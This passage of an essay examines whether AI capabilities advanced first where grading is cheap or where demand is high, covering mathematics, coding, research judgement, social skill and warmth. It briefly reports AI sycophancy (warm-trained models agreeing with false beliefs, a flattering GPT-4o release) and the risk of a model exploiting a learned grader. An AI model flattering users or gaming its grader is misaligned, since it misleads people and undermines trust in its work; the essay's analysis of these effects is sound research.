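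Experiments with reasoning models fit this account. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. People who compared replies preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks, which depend on the reader's taste.

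The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail in January 2025. It trained one model by reinforcement learning, using simple rules to check final answers and the format of replies. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The team avoided using another neural network as the grader because the model might learn to exploit it. The team also reported little improvement in software engineering, where running the tests took too long for large-scale training. Customers would pay far more for software than for competition mathematics, so demand can't explain why the model improved more at mathematics.

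Progress sped up in 2025, but exact grading did not produce the sudden leap that some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily verified programming. METR's horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, links the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes a sizeable share of computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

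### Separating demand from checkability

Sorting skills by both demand and checkability gives four cases. "Direct demand" here means what outside buyers would pay for the skill itself.

| | Cheap, reliable grading | Costly or unreliable grading |
|---|---|---|
| **Large direct demand** | Coding, account changes in customer service: very fast progress | Care, teaching, management: uneven progress |
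| **Little direct demand** | Mathematics, board games: very fast progress | Judging philosophical arguments: still behind people |

If demand alone decided which skills came first, the top row would be ahead of the bottom row, and if ease of checking alone decided it, the left column would be ahead of the right.

Coding is both in demand and easy to train, so its success is consistent with either explanation. Differences between coding skills are better evidence. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real software tasks. Its changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent, but reviewers judged none ready to use because of missing documentation, weak tests or poor style. Customers wanted good documentation, tests and style as well as working code, but a model trained to pass tests would have learned only some of these. FrontierCode now measures many of the neglected qualities,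 and Fable 5.2 scores nearly half, so they could evidently be trained.

Mathematics brings in little money directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The work now within reach* described how an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. That is less than half of what Anthropic's average large customer spends in a year. Two years earlier, general chatbots had struggled with school competitions. Mathematical work can be graded exceptionally well. A program can compare a final number with the right one, and the proof-checking language Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof.

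AI has progressed more slowly in care, teaching and management, despite their large wage bills. American managers alone earn about $1.4 trillion a year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. But wages overstate what developers could earn from this work. Schools have fixed budgets, many people object to AI carers, and companion products have attracted lawsuits. Slow progress could therefore reflect weak effective demand as well as the difficulty of grading AI's work.

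AI companies' own research avoids most of those difficulties. The companies strongly want AI that can choose good experiments, can pay for it, and keep the whole benefit. If demand were enough, research judgement should have advanced about as fast as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise found that models performed unevenly in real research.

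This is the best evidence in the table for checkability, but METR used only a few judgement tasks, and designing an evaluation may be harder than writing code. Models have also improved quickly, from clearly below the bar on evaluation design to what METR calls "borderline above the bar" with Opus 5.5 a year later. Poor grading may have delayed research judgement by a year or two without preventing it.

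The bottom right cell covers work that is neither in demand nor easy to develop. METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. That result fits both explanations, since hardly anyone pays for this work and experts disagree about the answers.

The cells suggest that checkability predicts which skills moved first better than demand does, and that demand mattered more among skills developers already knew how to grade. But demand can also make skills easier to check. Companies wrote automated tests for decades because broken software cost them money, and AI developers could then train on those tests. Cognition's maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task turning their own taste into a checklist. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used similar checklists to train a model on medical questions, and the model scored over a quarter higher on HealthBench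 than one trained with a simpler method of rating replies. A large buyer of teaching or care could pay for graders too, though each checklist would still need testing against outcomes for pupils or patients.

### Prestige and transfer in mathematics

The case for checkability is weaker if AI companies had other strong reasons to pursue mathematics, and prestige is an obvious one. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and the news reached many people outside mathematics. A famous proof helps a company recruit researchers and raise money.

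Prestige can explain why the companies tried, but not why some attempts succeeded and others didn't. OpenAI also wanted recognition for literature. In March 2025 Sam Altman posted a short story by an unreleased model that the company had trained for creative writing. No literary achievement by an AI since then has had the standing of the Navier–Stokes solution, though it is hard to say what would count as one. With similar ambition, companies seem to have achieved more where answers could be graded as right or wrong.

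Companies might also train on mathematics because it improves reasoning that they can sell for other uses. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models and found that, for most of those strong in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, the effect on other areas depended on the method. Reinforcement learning improved performance there too, but training the model to copy worked solutions often worsened it.

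If transfer to other skills was the main reason labs worked on mathematics, then mathematics had a large indirect demand, and its place in the bottom row is wrong. The market for training tasks gives some reason to doubt that transfer was the main reason. Before the advances of 2026, labs reportedly became less interested in buying mathematics tasks because other skills gained less from them, while orders for coding tasks held up. Labs may have continued with mathematics tasks of their own, but the decline suggests they did not regard mathematics as the best way to improve other skills. Even a lab that wanted only general reasoning would have had reason to train it on mathematics, because the answers are easy to grade, so the explanations based on transfer and ease of grading partly overlap.

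### Did social skill come free?

Language models learn from enormous numbers of conversations, letters, novels and requests for advice, so they might have picked up much of the skill needed to deal with people before developers invested in it specifically. Low investment would then be a sign of early success, because a developer gains little from improving what already works well.

The dates support this view surprisingly well, since models could write kind, suitable replies before they could finish a day of software work. The ChatGPT answers that outscored doctors' for empathy came from December 2022, more than two years before Claude Code. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six models standard tests of emotional intelligence, which describe a situation and ask for the best response. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier testing. In five-minute text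 conversations run by Jones and Bergen (2025), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

But that skill was not entirely free, since developers had paid people to rate chatbots' replies. Therabot's developers at Dartmouth College first trained a model on conversations from online support groups, and it responded to users' sadness by saying it was depressed too. They then tried transcripts of therapy sessions, which produced clichés, and eventually wrote their own examples of good practice. Those models were much weaker than today's, but the training text was also part of the problem, because relatively few of the many sympathetic messages people write online show good treatment.

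Short tests also leave out what makes care and teaching difficult. A doctor, for example, has to find out what a confused patient forgot to mention. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 British adults on medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who asked the same models for help named one in under 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Some of those who asked the models left out important details, and some misunderstood good advice.

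The team then replaced the people with AI-simulated patients, which did better than the people and did not reliably predict where people would fail. This matters for τ²-Bench and other tests with simulated customers, because a simulated customer tends to state the problem clearly. Tests that use an AI as judge have a similar weakness. The judge learned from much of the same text as the model it grades, so both may mistake a sympathetic tone for useful help.

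If AI models' social skills developed without being a target, they were mainly the skills needed for a single reply. There is much less evidence that models can notice over several months that a pupil has lost confidence, and strong early results on short tests could lead developers to think these longer-term social skills are finished too.

### The price of warmth

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, rewrote several thousand ordinary replies in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models on them. They tested the models on general knowledge, false claims and medical questions. The warm versions' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also said they were feeling sad, the gap grew to almost 12 points. Warm versions were also about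 40 percent more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

The team also trained some models in the same way to sound cold, and those stayed about as accurate as the originals, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors. A plausible explanation for the errors is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and the models learned kindness and softening the truth together. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in persuasion, where the methods that made models more convincing tended to make their claims less accurate.

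This trade-off reduces the return on interpersonal research, since a developer must spend more to get both warmth and accuracy. It may not be permanent, because the Oxford team rewarded only style, and a developer could also grade replies for accuracy. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one small exception. A company that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.
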